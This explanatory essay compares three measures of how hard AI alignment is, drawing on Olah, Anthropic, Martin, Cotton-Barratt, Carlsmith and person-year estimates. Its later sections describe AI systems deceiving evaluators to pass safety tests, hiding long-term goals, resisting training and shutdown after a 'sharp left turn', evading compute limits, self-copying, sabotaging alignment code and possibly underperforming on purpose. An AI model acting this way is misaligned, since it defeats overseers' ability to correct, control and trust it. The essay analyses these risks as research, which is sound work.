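# Three ways to measure how hard AI alignment is: required effort, sufficient method, and chance of success by a deadline

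## What do people mean when they call alignment hard?

AI alignment is the task of getting an AI system to try to do what its developers or users intend, reliably enough for the purpose at hand. Research on it ranges from making today's chatbots behave well to preparing for superintelligence, AI that far outperforms human experts at almost every cognitive task. Researchers disagree widely about how hard alignment is, and the answer matters for deciding what to work on and what to build. If alignment is easy, effort might do more good on other AI risks, such as misuse. If it is out of reach, it may be sensible not to build the most capable systems at all.

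Some of the disagreement comes from the word "hard". One person who declares that alignment is hard may mean that it needs a great deal of work. Another may mean that today's methods will not do and only a more advanced one will. Someone else may mean that people probably won't manage it in time. Each reading has its own measure:

- *Required effort* is the total work it takes to reach the target, in a stated unit such as person-years or a share of development cost.
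- *Technique threshold* is the least sophisticated method, on a ranked list of methods, that is enough to reach the target.
- *Chance of success by the deadline* is the probability that researchers reach the target, and developers apply the solution, before dangerous systems arrive.

The *target* is the kind of system people want to align, together with the risk of failure they will accept. Required effort and technique threshold describe the problem itself. The chance of success also depends on how people respond to the problem. For example, doubling the number of researchers does not change how much work alignment needs, but it may well raise the chance that they finish in time.

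Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's best-known pessimists, relies on this difference in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He does not claim that any of the difficulties he lists would be unsolvable if scientists had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He gives an example from neural-network design. For decades most networks used sigmoid functions, which are complicated and pass the training signal poorly through many layers. The function that later replaced them just computes max(x, 0), and it works much better. Yudkowsky worries that researchers will have only the equivalent of sigmoids when they make the first attempt that really counts, even if a very simple solution could be found later.

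The *deadline* is the unknown date at which AI systems become dangerous enough that nobody could undo a failure of alignment. For example, if the first system able to resist every attempt to shut it down goes into use in June 2031, that month is the deadline, whether or not anyone notices at the time. A *world* is one complete way things might be, including how hard alignment is and how people respond to it. In one such world, training on human feedback is enough to align very capable systems, but two of the three leading companies do it carelessly. Success in that world still depends partly on luck, so we can ask how probable it is.

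A *credence* is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 that success is 90% likely and a credence of 0.5 that it is 10% likely. Their overall chance of success is then 50%, which is not the chance in either case.

### Olah's chart

In 2023 Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, posted a sketch of how people's beliefs about the difficulty of alignment differ. Its horizontal axis has five labels, from easy to hard: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P vs NP, and impossible. Apollo is the American programme that put people on the Moon, and P vs NP is the open mathematical question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. The curves show the beliefs of different camps, one of which is labelled Anthropic. A narrower curve would mean more confidence about the difficulty.

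The chart has no numbers, but *Understanding how hard alignment is* offers some for a similar set of camps. The essay takes the years humanity would need to build aligned AGI (artificial general intelligence) if nobody built it before being more than 95% confident that it was safe, and divides them by the years humanity would need to build AGI in the world as it is. If AGI would otherwise take ten years, a ratio of 1.5 means five extra years. The ratio is roughly 1 for machine-learning researchers who dismiss the problem and about 1.1 to 1.5 for frontier laboratories such as DeepMind and OpenAI. Many researchers at places like the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, give substantial credence to a ratio of 2 or more, with a long tail above that. These figures are one writer's reading of what each camp's position implies, so they are useful mainly for the rough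 size of the gaps. They also measure required effort in calendar time instead of labour.

It is less clear what Olah's axis measures. One commenter on *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* suggested that person-hours could roughly replace it. Total work fits the left of the chart tolerably well, but not the right. *How hard a problem is alignment?* (2026) roughly estimates that P vs NP would take about a hundredth of the labour that went into Apollo, or less, so ranking by labour would reverse the chart's order for the two. The essay concludes that beyond Apollo the axis tracks how far the problem calls for a new way of thinking that money and staff cannot simply supply.

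Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, places worlds on the chart by the kind of problem they contain. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he writes that if developers only have to train away bad behaviour they can easily detect, the world is a trivial or steam-engine one. He thinks an Apollo-sized problem is still very possible, because the hard parts have barely appeared yet. People can still check current models by reading transcripts, but they will lose that check once models act in ways too complex for a human to follow, or learn to hide their misalignment well. He is somewhat sceptical that alignment is as hard as P vs NP, though he thinks it could come close, and he puts his own view near the Anthropic curve.

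Hubinger also expects developers to succeed in a steam-engine world, and *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* is a reply to that claim. The essay's example is Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, who built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769 without brakes, since no earlier steam device had needed them. He allegedly drove it into a wall. Cugnot's mistake could be fixed afterwards, but a developer of superintelligence might not get the chance to fix an equivalent one, even if the fix would have taken only a little tinkering. A developer might also know how to align the system but skip the work for fear of a competitor. In both cases, the developer fails even though the required effort is small.

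Several commenters objected that this misreads the chart. One thought that Olah's axis, read charitably, already includes the difficulty of having no second try. Another took "steam-engine world" to mean a world where nobody has to get it right the first time. A third thought Olah meant a world where today's training and testing methods, or others no harder to develop, keep working all the way up to superintelligence. That last reading is a technique threshold. The essay is about the chance of success, and the suggestion about person-hours is about required effort, so the discussion of this one chart involves all three measures. The chart is still useful for comparing how confident people are, but two people who both choose "Apollo" may not agree, because they may be using different measures.

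### Anthropic's three scenarios

Olah's chart illustrates an idea that also appears in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). The company treats the difficulty of building safe advanced AI as a spectrum from very easy to impossible. It divides this spectrum into optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios, and considers a wide range of scenarios plausible. The descriptions of these scenarios switch between measures of difficulty, although their names suggest a single scale.

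The optimistic scenario is mostly about methods. In it, existing methods are "already largely sufficient", and Anthropic names two. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. In Constitutional AI, an AI model supplies much of that feedback by applying a written list of principles. Under this description, applying these methods well could still take an enormous amount of labour. The scenario also includes a claim about outcomes, that catastrophic safety failures are very unlikely. That claim follows from having sufficient methods only if developers use them.

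The company defines the intermediate scenario by the effort required. Avoiding catastrophe takes "a substantial scientific and engineering effort", and enough focused work will achieve it. Within this scenario, the company distinguishes cases by method. In "medium-easy" cases, developers can make a lot of progress by refining methods like Constitutional AI. In "medium-hard" cases, the best bet is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a neural network carries out internally.

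In the pessimistic scenario the problem is "essentially unsolvable", because people cannot dictate values to a system broadly more capable than themselves. The three measures agree here, since no amount of work is enough, no method on the list is sufficient, and the chance of success is zero however distant the deadline. They differ again in a variant that Anthropic calls "near-pessimistic", where the right response could be to halt AI progress and put everyone's effort into safety research in the meantime. A halt makes sense only if the problem has a solution that would otherwise come too late. So "near-pessimistic" is best read as a claim about the chance of success by the deadline, and it is the only scenario in which the difficulty depends mainly on time.

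Mixing measures does little harm in a document meant to explain a company's research strategy, but it causes more trouble when someone tries to turn the scenarios into a scale, as Sammy Martin did a few months later in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023). Martin defines alignment difficulty as "the degree of complexity and effort required" to make an AI system's behaviour conform to human values and expectations well enough to deal with the risks. This definition sounds like a measure of required effort, but his ten levels, which run from alignment by default to impossibility, sort worlds by which technique would be sufficient.

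Martin writes that he does not know how technically difficult each method will turn out to be. Interpretability might prove much easier to develop than scalable oversight (methods that help people supervise AI on tasks they cannot check unaided), even though he ranks oversight that uses interpretability higher because it would catch deception that the other kind misses. He also says that later techniques include and build on earlier ones. If that held strictly, total work would have to rise with each level, since anyone at level six would already have done the work for level four. Because these two remarks are in tension, it is safest to read the ten-level scale as a ranking of methods and ignore the word "effort" in the definition.

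### Aligned well enough for what?

None of the three measures can be given a value until someone defines what it means to align AI "well enough", which Martin says can be understood in two ways. On the stricter one, a technique must keep working however intelligent the system becomes. On the other, it only has to produce aligned systems that are safe to deploy and capable enough to reduce the remaining risk from unaligned AI. Such systems might do alignment research quickly and safely, strengthen cyberdefence, or prevent anyone from building a more dangerous AI. According to Martin, the researcher Jan Leike and colleagues hold that there is no known method that scales indefinitely, but that one isn't needed yet because it would be enough to align an AI that can automate alignment research.

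A technique that meets the stricter standard also meets the looser one, so the looser target can never need more work or a more advanced method, and can never be less likely to be met by a given date. How much easier the looser target is depends on how capable the helpful AI must be, and people disagree about that too. Two researchers could agree on how hard it is to align a system of any given capability and still disagree about whether "alignment" is hard, because one thinks a moderately capable assistant would be enough and the other thinks only a superintelligence would. Martin returned to the issue a year later in *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, which ties difficulty to the "High Impact Tasks" an AI would have to perform.

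The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) has worked out a target in more detail, in the opening essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* On his definition, people have solved the problem if they meet four conditions:

- Safety: they avoid a "loss of control", in which AIs that seek power against the intentions of their users and designers end up as the dominant actors on the planet.
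- Benefits: they gain access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, whether or not they go on to use them.
- Creation: they build superintelligent AI agents.
- Elicitation: they become able to draw out the main beneficial capabilities of those agents safely.

Failing on Safety counts as failing on alignment, but an outcome that meets Safety and misses another condition is neither a failure nor a solution. If nobody builds superintelligent agents, people have "avoided" the problem. If they build such agents and keep control, but can safely use them only for limited purposes such as mathematical research, they have "handled" it. Forecasters who estimate the chance of solving alignment are therefore estimating something different from those who estimate the chance of avoiding catastrophe, which should be at least as high.

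Carlsmith contrasts his definition with several stricter ones. "Safety at all scales" would require the ability to progress safely to the most powerful agents anyone could ever build. "Fully competitive safety" would require doing so while keeping pace with extremely incautious rivals, so safety could take almost no extra resources. "Permanent safety" would require that loss of control never happen. He declines to aim at any of these, mainly because people who have solved the problem in his sense would have safe, superintelligent AI to help with whatever comes next. If that AI could not find a safe way to go further, he argues, unaided humans would not have found one either. His target guarantees rather little about the future, since one developer could solve the problem as he defines it and a loss of control could still follow within a few decades. He accepts this, and says that a solution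 in his sense is not enough on its own under heavy competition.

How hard alignment is depends as much on the acceptable risk as on the kind of system. For its ratio of years, *Understanding how hard alignment is* assumes that humanity waits until it is more than 95% confident of safety, which allows up to a one-in-twenty chance of being wrong. Someone who insisted on one in a thousand would wait longer and get a higher ratio for the same world. Under that stricter limit, a method good enough at one in twenty, such as careful RLHF, might no longer qualify, and the chance of having an acceptable solution before the deadline might drop.

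## How much work would alignment take?

Required effort is the amount of work alignment would take, and nobody knows that amount even to within a factor of ten. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described a way to reason about such problems in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). His examples include building an economical fusion reactor and writing down a concrete description of human values. He contrasts them with giving every child a laptop, which would also be hard, but whose cost a planner could estimate fairly well in advance.

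### A threshold of unknown size

In Cotton-Barratt's model, each problem has a difficulty, D, which is the amount of resources needed to solve it completely. Spending less than D achieves nothing, so a graph of success against spending, drawn in hindsight, would show a single step at D. Because nobody knows D in advance, the chance of success as judged beforehand rises gradually with the amount spent.

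How fast it rises depends on how likely each value of D seemed before the work began. Cotton-Barratt considers cases of deep uncertainty, where no range from X to 10X has more than about a 30% chance of containing D. He suggests picking a lowest plausible difficulty, x, and a highest, y, and treating every order of magnitude between them as equally likely. Under this log-uniform distribution, D is as likely to fall between 1,000 and 2,000 as between 100,000 and 200,000, because both ranges span a factor of two. Real beliefs would probably peak somewhere in the middle, but in his example the log-uniform distribution is never off by much more than a factor of two over the central range.

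The chance of success by the time people have spent z is then the fraction of the range from x to y that they have covered, on a logarithmic scale:

chance of success by z = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that alignment could take anything from 1,000 to 10 million person-years. That range spans four factors of ten, so each one adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. The chance is then 25% by 10,000 person-years, 50% by 100,000 and 75% by a million.

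Doubling z always adds ln(2)/ln(y/x), which is about 7.5 points here. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 person-years therefore adds as much as going from one million to two million, although the second step takes a hundred times more work. Each extra person-year adds less as the total grows. The gain per person-year is the slope of the curve, 1/(z × ln(y/x)), which is ten times smaller at 100,000 person-years than at 10,000.

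These are the chances before work begins. Suppose people have spent 10,000 person-years without finding a solution, and would have recognised one if they had found it. They can rule out every D below 10,000 and spread the probability over the remaining values, which changes the slope to 1/(z × ln(y/z)). In the example, the next doubling has a 10% chance of succeeding instead of 7.5%, and the chance of success only reaches 50% at a total of about 316,000 person-years.

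Failure raises the chance that the next doubling of effort will succeed because the range has a firm upper end. If people had spent five million person-years without success, the model would make them certain to succeed by ten million. Someone with no idea of the scale could instead use a Pareto distribution, which has no upper end. Its slope after spending z without success is α/z, where a lower α means that very high difficulties are more likely. Each doubling has the same chance of success, 1 − 2^(−α), however much effort has already failed. Cotton-Barratt suspects that people will find it easier to name an upper limit than to choose α.

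Both versions are inaccurate when people know something definite about the problem. If alignment required 20,000 person-years of routine testing as well as research of unknown difficulty, there would be no chance of finishing before 20,000 person-years, but a good chance of finishing soon after if the research turned out to be easy. If a slow but dependable method would certainly work at 100,000 person-years, D could not be higher than that, and much of the probability would be at exactly that figure. People can also often tell that they are nowhere near a solution. Nobody expects the next $100 spent on fusion today to solve it, although both formulas give that a small chance.

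The model's formulas also assume that a solution exists. Cotton-Barratt made this point when a reader asked how long he would expect to practise a Harry Potter spell before it worked. If the task is possible with probability p, the value of working on it is p times what it would be if the task were known to be possible. With p at 80% in the example above, the chance of success by 10,000 person-years drops from 25% to 20%. If there is still no solution at that point, p falls to 75%, because failure is somewhat more likely if the task is impossible. Cotton-Barratt thinks people can usually skip this calculation and multiply by their current best guess at p.

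### Units of effort

The "resources" in the model could be anything people spend, and the choice of unit changes the answer for alignment. Person-years make it easy to compare alignment with past projects. Money also covers computing and equipment, but the amount of labour it buys varies a lot. *How hard a problem is alignment?* puts the cost of Apollo at roughly $200 billion in current money, or about $60,000 per person-year it assigns to NASA's programme. A researcher at a frontier AI company probably costs several times that per year, excluding computing, so Apollo's budget would buy far fewer person-years of alignment work.

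Another option is to state the work as a share of what the AI system costs to develop. Researchers call this extra cost an alignment tax or safety tax. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, an entry in the forum's reference wiki, counts developer time, extra computing and lost performance in the tax as well as money. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI governance, used such shares to sort people's views in his 2018 research agenda for that field:

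- Easy: developers can prevent catastrophic risks, with high reliability, for 1% to 10% of the cost of the system.
- Medium: doing so costs 10% to 100% as much as the system, in money, time or whatever else suits the case.
- Hard or near impossible: it costs more than 100%, perhaps much more, like building a spacecraft for a Moon landing without a single test launch.

Dafoe splits the medium band further by whether developers will have good reasons to put in the effort. On the most optimistic view, companies already want safe systems for the same reason they want bridges to stay up. On the most pessimistic view, profit, competition and overconfidence make companies too impatient to spend two more years on a problem that is nearly impossible without that time but manageable with it. People who hold these views may agree completely about the required effort and disagree only about how developers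 will respond.

Shares of cost are useful for thinking about competition, because a company may survive against a careless rival if it pays 5% extra but not if it pays 300% extra. They are less useful for describing the problem, since they depend on how expensive AI development is. A $10 billion research programme is 100% of the cost of a $10 billion system and 10% of the cost of a $100 billion one. That difference in system cost alone would move alignment from the edge of Dafoe's hard band to the edge of his easy one.

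The share also depends on where developers apply the expensive method. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* (2026) proposes reserving costly, specialised agents for the fewer than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If the safe agent cost six times as much as an ordinary one, using it for every task would add 500% to costs, but using it for 1% of equally large tasks would add only 5%. This works only if developers can tell in advance which tasks are dangerous. For example, tidying a spreadsheet would be classed as safe, but an ordinary agent might copy itself to an outside server while doing it.

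Some alignment work may even improve a model's performance. A commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* accepts that RLHF can improve both alignment and performance, as users judge it. But he thinks that training a model purely to be helpful, with no reward for harmlessness, would probably make it even more capable. If he is right, training the model to refuse dangerous requests still reduces its capability, but the gain from the rest of the training hides the loss.

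A developer in a race may care more about how many months alignment adds. According to an introductory note to *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Yudkowsky expect the first developers of AGI to have to stop and rebuild large parts of their systems. The note concludes that a cautious developer needs more than a year's lead over less cautious ones. The list itself, from 2017, covers what might delay a company that could have a self-improving AI within a year if it ignored safety. For example, the company might want an alarm for certain kinds of thought, but nobody can read the system's thoughts well enough to build one. It might then have to spend many months retraining the whole system so that its parts are easier to separate. The list comes with a warning that these are quick, narrow examples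 and that the worst difficulties would come earlier. The examples show how delays might arise but don't establish how long they would last.

A lead measured in months depends on how far behind the rivals are. If a repair takes eight months, it takes that long whether the nearest rival is three months behind or eighteen. *Serial time*, the years a piece of research needs however many people work on it, is a property of the problem itself. Suppose one problem requires 50,000 person-years of separate experiments, while another requires the same labour spread over ten discoveries that must be made in order, each taking three years. With enough staff, people might finish the first in a couple of years, but the second would take thirty. An estimate of required effort in person-years alone would miss this difference.

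### When the bill changes as AI improves

All these units treat the effort as one fixed quantity, but more powerful systems may need more safety work. In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) therefore lets the total safety work needed, S, vary with the level of capability, C. He measures both by the work put into them, and the safety tax is the ratio of S to C.

He distinguishes problems that people can solve once from problems that keep growing. Fire-resistant materials are an example of the first kind, since builders can keep using them even in much larger buildings than their inventors had in mind. Computer security is an example of the second, because each advance in the underlying technology opens new ways to attack it. S levels off once someone solves a problem of the first kind, but keeps climbing for the second. Most real problems are mixtures, as even a clean solution tends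 to need some ongoing work.

Cotton-Barratt expects the tax on a dangerous technology to start low, rise to a peak and then settle at a steady level. A weak technology needs few precautions. As it becomes more powerful, developers have to take more precautions and also do the research needed to invent them. At technological maturity no research remains, so the tax covers only the routine work of operating safely. He thinks the peak for AI will probably come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent.

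An invented example shows why the peak matters. By the time developers have put 10,000 person-years into capabilities, they need 500 of safety work. At 100,000 they need 150,000, and at a million they need 200,000. The tax goes from 5% to 150% and then down to 20%, so in Dafoe's terms the problem is easy, then hard, then medium. Someone who looked only at the final total would miss the stage when safety needs more work than capabilities. Cotton-Barratt guesses that whether people can coordinate to do the safety work depends most on the height of the peak, and then on how suddenly it arrives. They should have a relatively easy time if the tax never goes above 0.1%, but they will need very serious coordination if safety ever needs a thousand times as much work as capabilities.

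### An estimate in person-years

The model needs numbers to be of practical use, and *How hard a problem is alignment?* is the most direct attempt to supply them. It estimates the labour behind two labels on Olah's chart, steam engine and Apollo, and examines how far each project had got after as much work as people have now put into alignment.

The steam engine estimate includes only safety work by people whose main job was safety. It comes to about 15,000 to 30,000 person-years between 1700 and 1900. Boiler inspectors account for 10,000 to 20,000 of these, and the creation of thermodynamics for only 500 to 1,200. The Apollo estimate includes all the rocketry that led to the Moon landings, because the author found it hard to separate safety from the rest. It comes to about 3.5 million person-years from 1903 to 1972, nearly all of them in NASA's own programme, and would be lower if it covered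 only safety.

The historical figures are Fermi estimates by the language model Claude Opus 4.5, rough totals made by multiplying several guesses together. Language models also estimated the work on alignment since 2001. They started from a published count of full-time safety researchers and adjusted it to include part-time and academic work. They disagreed about the size of the adjustment, so their estimates ran from about 3,500 to about 26,000 person-years. After adding some research on how neural networks learn, the author gets a range of 3,600 to 27,000 person-years, with a geometric mean near 10,000. One of ChatGPT's ranges does not overlap with either of Claude's comparable ones, and the author could not find a clear reason. The essay considers whether one of the models was deliberately doing the task badly.

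The comparison then looks like this:

| Person-years of work | Steam-engine safety | Rocketry |
|---|---|---|
| 3,600 | About 1870: safety valves exist and thermodynamics is well under way | 1945: V-2 rockets have flown about 200 miles |
| 10,000 | 1880s | About 1950: American teams have test-fired captured V-2s and are designing a successor |
| 27,000 | 1895 or later: nearly or completely finished | 1954: the American Redstone missile has flown about 200 miles |

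The author judges that alignment is less complete than steam-engine safety was after the same amount of work, but further along than rocketry was. Alignment would therefore take more total work than steam-engine safety but less than rocketry. The comparison with steam is a little unfair because the essay describes steam safety as close to done at 10,000 person-years, although its own total implies that the work was only between one-third and two-thirds complete.

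The author guesses that alignment is about 10% done, or perhaps 20% excluding routine, detailed work like that of the boiler inspectors. Dividing the midpoint estimate of work so far, 10,000 person-years, by these shares gives totals of 100,000 and 50,000 person-years. The higher total is three to seven times the work that went into steam-engine safety and about a thirty-fifth of the work that went into Apollo. The lower total excludes routine work, so the two aren't estimates of the same thing. If the work so far is between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years, the total could be anywhere from 18,000 to 270,000.

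This calculation depends heavily on the share of the work already done, which the author says is a gut feeling based on a long survey of progress since 2022. For example, in 2025 researchers discovered that training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in general, and within about four months several teams had published explanations of why. That is decent evidence that the field is moving, but it doesn't show how much work is left.

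Dividing by the share done also assumes that the rest of the work will go as quickly as the work so far. The author doubts this and expects a long final stage in which people know roughly what to do but have to keep reducing the chance of failure. If 10% means a tenth of the necessary insights, and the last insights or checks take far more labour than the first, the total could be well above 100,000.

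The threshold model shows roughly how much the gut feeling adds. With the invented range of 1,000 to 10 million person-years, someone who knew only that 10,000 had not been enough would give about a 10% chance to a total between 50,000 and 100,000. Anyone much more confident than that is relying on a view of how far the field has come.

### Is there a threshold at all?

*How hard a problem is alignment?* describes safety work as a gradual process in which engineers add precautions and patch holes until the result is safe enough, rather than a task that people either finish or don't. Its author expects AI safety to resemble air safety or nuclear safety more than cryptography, where a single hard discovery can settle a question.

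Effort can have diminishing returns in that case too. Cotton-Barratt extended his model to fields that contain many separate problems, with difficulties spread across several orders of magnitude. Suppose people solve the easiest problems first, and as many problems take between 100 and 1,000 units of work as take between 10 and 100. The harder batch then takes about ten times as much work and brings about the same benefit, so each doubling of effort is again worth roughly the same. But the field makes steady gains along the way, instead of waiting for one success that might come at any time.

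This result assumes that hard problems are as valuable on average as easy ones, and that no single discovery matters far more than the others. It is doubtful that safety meets the second condition. Fixing nine holes out of ten helps a lot against random accidents, but it may do very little against a superintelligence looking for the tenth. Someone who expects such an opponent has reason to think in terms of a threshold.

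Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, leans towards the view that risk falls gradually with effort, describing it as "very elastic to how much people try". Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports his view that political will for international coordination, together with significant investment in safety, could bring the existential risk from misalignment down to 7%. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, which summarises joint work with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, builds the same idea into a formal model. Competing developers divide their spending between safety and performance, and the amount they spend on safety sets the probability of a disaster, so the model doesn't need a level of spending that counts as "solved".

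Stating an acceptable level of risk largely removes the conflict. If more work steadily lowers the risk, D is the work needed to reach that level. Cotton-Barratt draws this as a set of contours, each showing how much safety work is needed to stay within a given risk limit as capabilities grow. The contours lie close together for a well-understood technology, and being safer mostly means adding spare protection against accidents. If a technology is poorly understood, as AI may be, the contours lie far apart, and a stricter limit could take many times more work. The threshold model is still misleading in one respect, because work that falls short of D counts for nothing in the model but may greatly reduce the danger.

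### What counts as a person-year?

Adding up person-years only makes sense if they are roughly interchangeable. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that resources vary and that researchers can be lucky or unlucky, but he thinks this would not change his results much. Such variation matters more when comparing projects from different centuries. Without the boiler inspectors, steam-engine safety took about 2,600 to 9,500 person-years. If alignment work so far has been mostly research, the midpoint estimate of 10,000 person-years means it has already used more research labour than steam-engine safety needed. This makes alignment look harder than the full totals do.

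One commenter on the 2026 estimate argued, conversely, that a modern person-year should achieve more than a nineteenth-century one, because researchers now have better tools and hear about each other's results sooner. The author replied that the 10% guess already reflects this, since it is based mostly on progress over the last five years. This reply answers the objection for the implied total, which uses only modern person-years, but is less convincing for the comparison with steam and rocketry.

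AI labour makes the effort much harder to measure. The essay suggests that a data centre full of capable and fairly trustworthy AI systems might do millions of person-years of alignment work in a few years. That would already be comparable to Apollo if measured by how long people would take to do the same work, but it might be quite small if measured by the hours people actually spent. According to the essay, people will probably still do the planning, supervision, checking and independent replication, and safety research involves an unusual amount of all of these.

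The share of the work that people must do limits how much AI can help. Suppose alignment takes 100,000 person-years and people must do 30% of it because they cannot yet trust AI with it. Even unlimited AI labour would leave 30,000 person-years of human work. AI systems might also create work. As the essay points out, researchers have already shown misaligned models sabotaging code for alignment research. A sabotaged experiment counts as AI work but leaves people with more to do. It is therefore best to give separate figures for human and AI labour, and to say how much of the AI's output people have checked.

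### Does the work ever end?

The work of alignment has a total only if it eventually ends. Martin suggested in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* that one could see alignment as keeping methods ahead of what the newest AI systems require. On that view, the work might end only when the systems stop improving.

The online note *alignment is infinite* separates a "big" alignment problem, making things go well as minds become more capable forever, from "small" ones, such as creating one particular system that is smarter than humanity and safe to create. It argues that the small problems are finite but the big one is infinite, because new ways of thinking will keep appearing and people cannot prepare for them properly in advance. Someone in 1900, for example, could hardly have foreseen the internet, let alone understood it well enough to manage it. According to the note, even a general method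 for handling every new way of thinking would have to keep developing, much as no fixed procedure could do all of mathematics.

This conflicts with Cotton-Barratt's steady final tax, which assumes that technology eventually reaches a point where nothing important is left to discover. If discoveries never run out, the tax may keep changing. The argument is fairly persuasive about minds that improve without limit, but it is weaker against a target like Carlsmith's, which does not require permanent safety. The effort required for that target can still be finite, and D still has a meaning. For the endless problem, one can only estimate how much work it needs each year, or what share of all research it should take up.

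## How sophisticated a method does alignment need?

Martin's ten-level scale measures the technique threshold for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake the world by greatly speeding up science and technology. A world is at level four if the fourth technique would align such systems and the first three would not. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* also marks two breaks, after levels three and seven, where the techniques below each break stop working for a shared reason.

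### When judging behaviour is enough

At the lowest three levels, developers can align a system by responding to what it does.

- Level 1 is alignment by default. Developers give ordinary instructions or rewards, and only have to avoid clearly bad goals such as making money unconditionally. This is enough if even superhuman systems follow the common-sense meaning of what people ask for.
- Level 2 is RLHF, applied carefully across a wide range of situations, including unusual ones. This is enough if systems tend to learn simple, honest strategies from careful ratings, even where a dishonest strategy would score higher.
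- Level 3 is Constitutional AI, whose AI feedback covers cases that human ratings miss. This is enough if the main fault of human feedback is that it is too sparse and unclear.

Careless developers can still fail in these worlds. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* describes an automated research system that tried to get around the limits on its computing time because its objective was to complete research, with no limit on resources. The system did not exploit any gap in its oversight, and people noticed what it was doing. At these levels, developers can usually fix such mistakes one at a time, like ordinary software bugs, as long as they do so consistently and progress isn't too fast for them.

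The break after level three comes from an argument by the AI risk analyst Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022). She imagines a company that trains a model on human feedback across many difficult tasks, until the model can do original scientific research. A model that capable would know that it was in training and what its evaluators were looking for. Evaluators make systematic mistakes, and when they do, an honest answer earns a lower rating than the answer they expect. For example, if the Catholic Church had trained such a model in the 1400s, it would have scored better by not saying that the Earth goes round the Sun.

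Training therefore favours doing whatever looks best to the evaluators, which Cotra calls "playing the training game". Developers could hire more thoughtful evaluators, vary the tests and penalise any bad behaviour they catch. Cotra expects these measures to remove the bad behaviour that people can recognise and test for. The resulting model would pass every safety test, either because it is honest or because it knows what the tests reward. People could not tell which from its behaviour, and the difference might matter a great deal once they had less control over the model.

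Cotra assumes that companies race ahead and take only basic precautions against an AI takeover. She uses this assumption to work out what would happen without further measures, not to predict what companies will do. Her argument is a good reason to put a break after level three, but it doesn't show which further measures would work.

### Better judges, and looking inside

Martin reads Cotra as arguing that human-level evaluation fails, while better-than-human evaluation might succeed. He labels this break "Behavioural Safety is Insufficient", which is slightly misleading, because levels four and five still rely on judging behaviour and developers only start to look inside the system at level six.

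- Level 4 is scalable oversight, with AI systems helping people to judge difficult work. This is enough if systems that would deceive a human evaluator learn to be honest under a sufficiently good one.
- Level 5 is scalable oversight with AI research assistance. Developers use AI systems aligned by the earlier techniques to invent better oversight. This is enough if those systems can do trustworthy research before anyone has to align something more dangerous.
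- Level 6 is oversight that uses advanced interpretability. Developers look for internal processes linked to deception and train against them. This is enough if a deceptive system can fool a perfect judge of behaviour but cannot hide what goes on inside it.
- Level 7 is experimenting with potentially catastrophic systems. Developers keep misaligned systems contained and study how the misalignment arises, without trying to train it away. This is enough if systems can defeat oversight but not containment, and if what researchers learn leads to methods that work outside the laboratory.

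Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe two approaches to scalable oversight. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, and training rewards the winner. Debate relies on the truth being easier to argue for than a falsehood. In iterated distillation and amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier parts for weaker AI systems to solve. The next system is then trained to do what the person can do with their help, and the process repeats.

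Levels four to seven also differ in how well a misaligned system hides its misalignment. The 2024 article describes a hypothetical assistant that aims for good ratings in the short term. It answers truthfully when somebody can check, but if a user asks for an economic forecast that nobody can check yet, it gives the answer the user would like. Better oversight could catch this at level four or five, since the system takes small opportunities to deceive.

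At level six, the system has a long-term goal and waits to act on it. In the article's example, a program produces excellent factory schedules until people trust it, passing up smaller gains along the way. At level seven, the system also protects its goal from being changed by training. Martin considers each successive form of concealment less likely than the last.

Level five looks circular, since people need aligned AI to work out how to align AI. Stephen McAleese, in *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* (2023), compares it to starting a car engine, which needs a small electric motor to get the pistons moving. An existing method such as RLHF could align a weak research system, which would help find a better method for a stronger one. McAleese points out that this achieves little unless the research system is easier to align than a superintelligence. He thinks it probably is somewhat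 easier, because accelerating alignment research is a narrower goal than making humanity flourish.

Even an honest research system might not be enough. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that alignment research contains many "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. AI systems could make systematic errors on these tasks that nobody detects, even if they weren't trying to sabotage them. People could also combine correct results into an overconfident assessment and deploy a misaligned system by accident. If this is right, level five also requires people to be able to tell good alignment research from research that only looks good.

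### When experience with weaker systems stops helping

The techniques up to level seven all assume that people can learn from systems they can control. After level seven, those lessons no longer carry over. Martin takes this break from Soares, who expects in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that AI systems will at some stage take a "sharp left turn". Their abilities would suddenly extend to fields far outside their training, such as physics and bioengineering, but their good behaviour would not.

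Soares's reason is that abilities and goals generalise differently. Many different tasks teach a system the same lessons about how to think accurately, and those lessons remain true in new fields. Nothing comparable pulls its goals towards what the developers want. He compares this with evolution, which selected human ancestors for passing on their genes. Humans became far more capable than other apes, but they invented condoms and did not start to care about passing on as many genes as possible.

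He also imagines a team that successfully trains its system to let operators shut it down. After the sharp left turn, the system reasons better than before and can work out that being shut down would stop it from achieving almost any goal. It then loses its trained willingness to be shut down. The team's earlier tests were accurate about the system as it was then, so more tests of the same kind would not have warned them.

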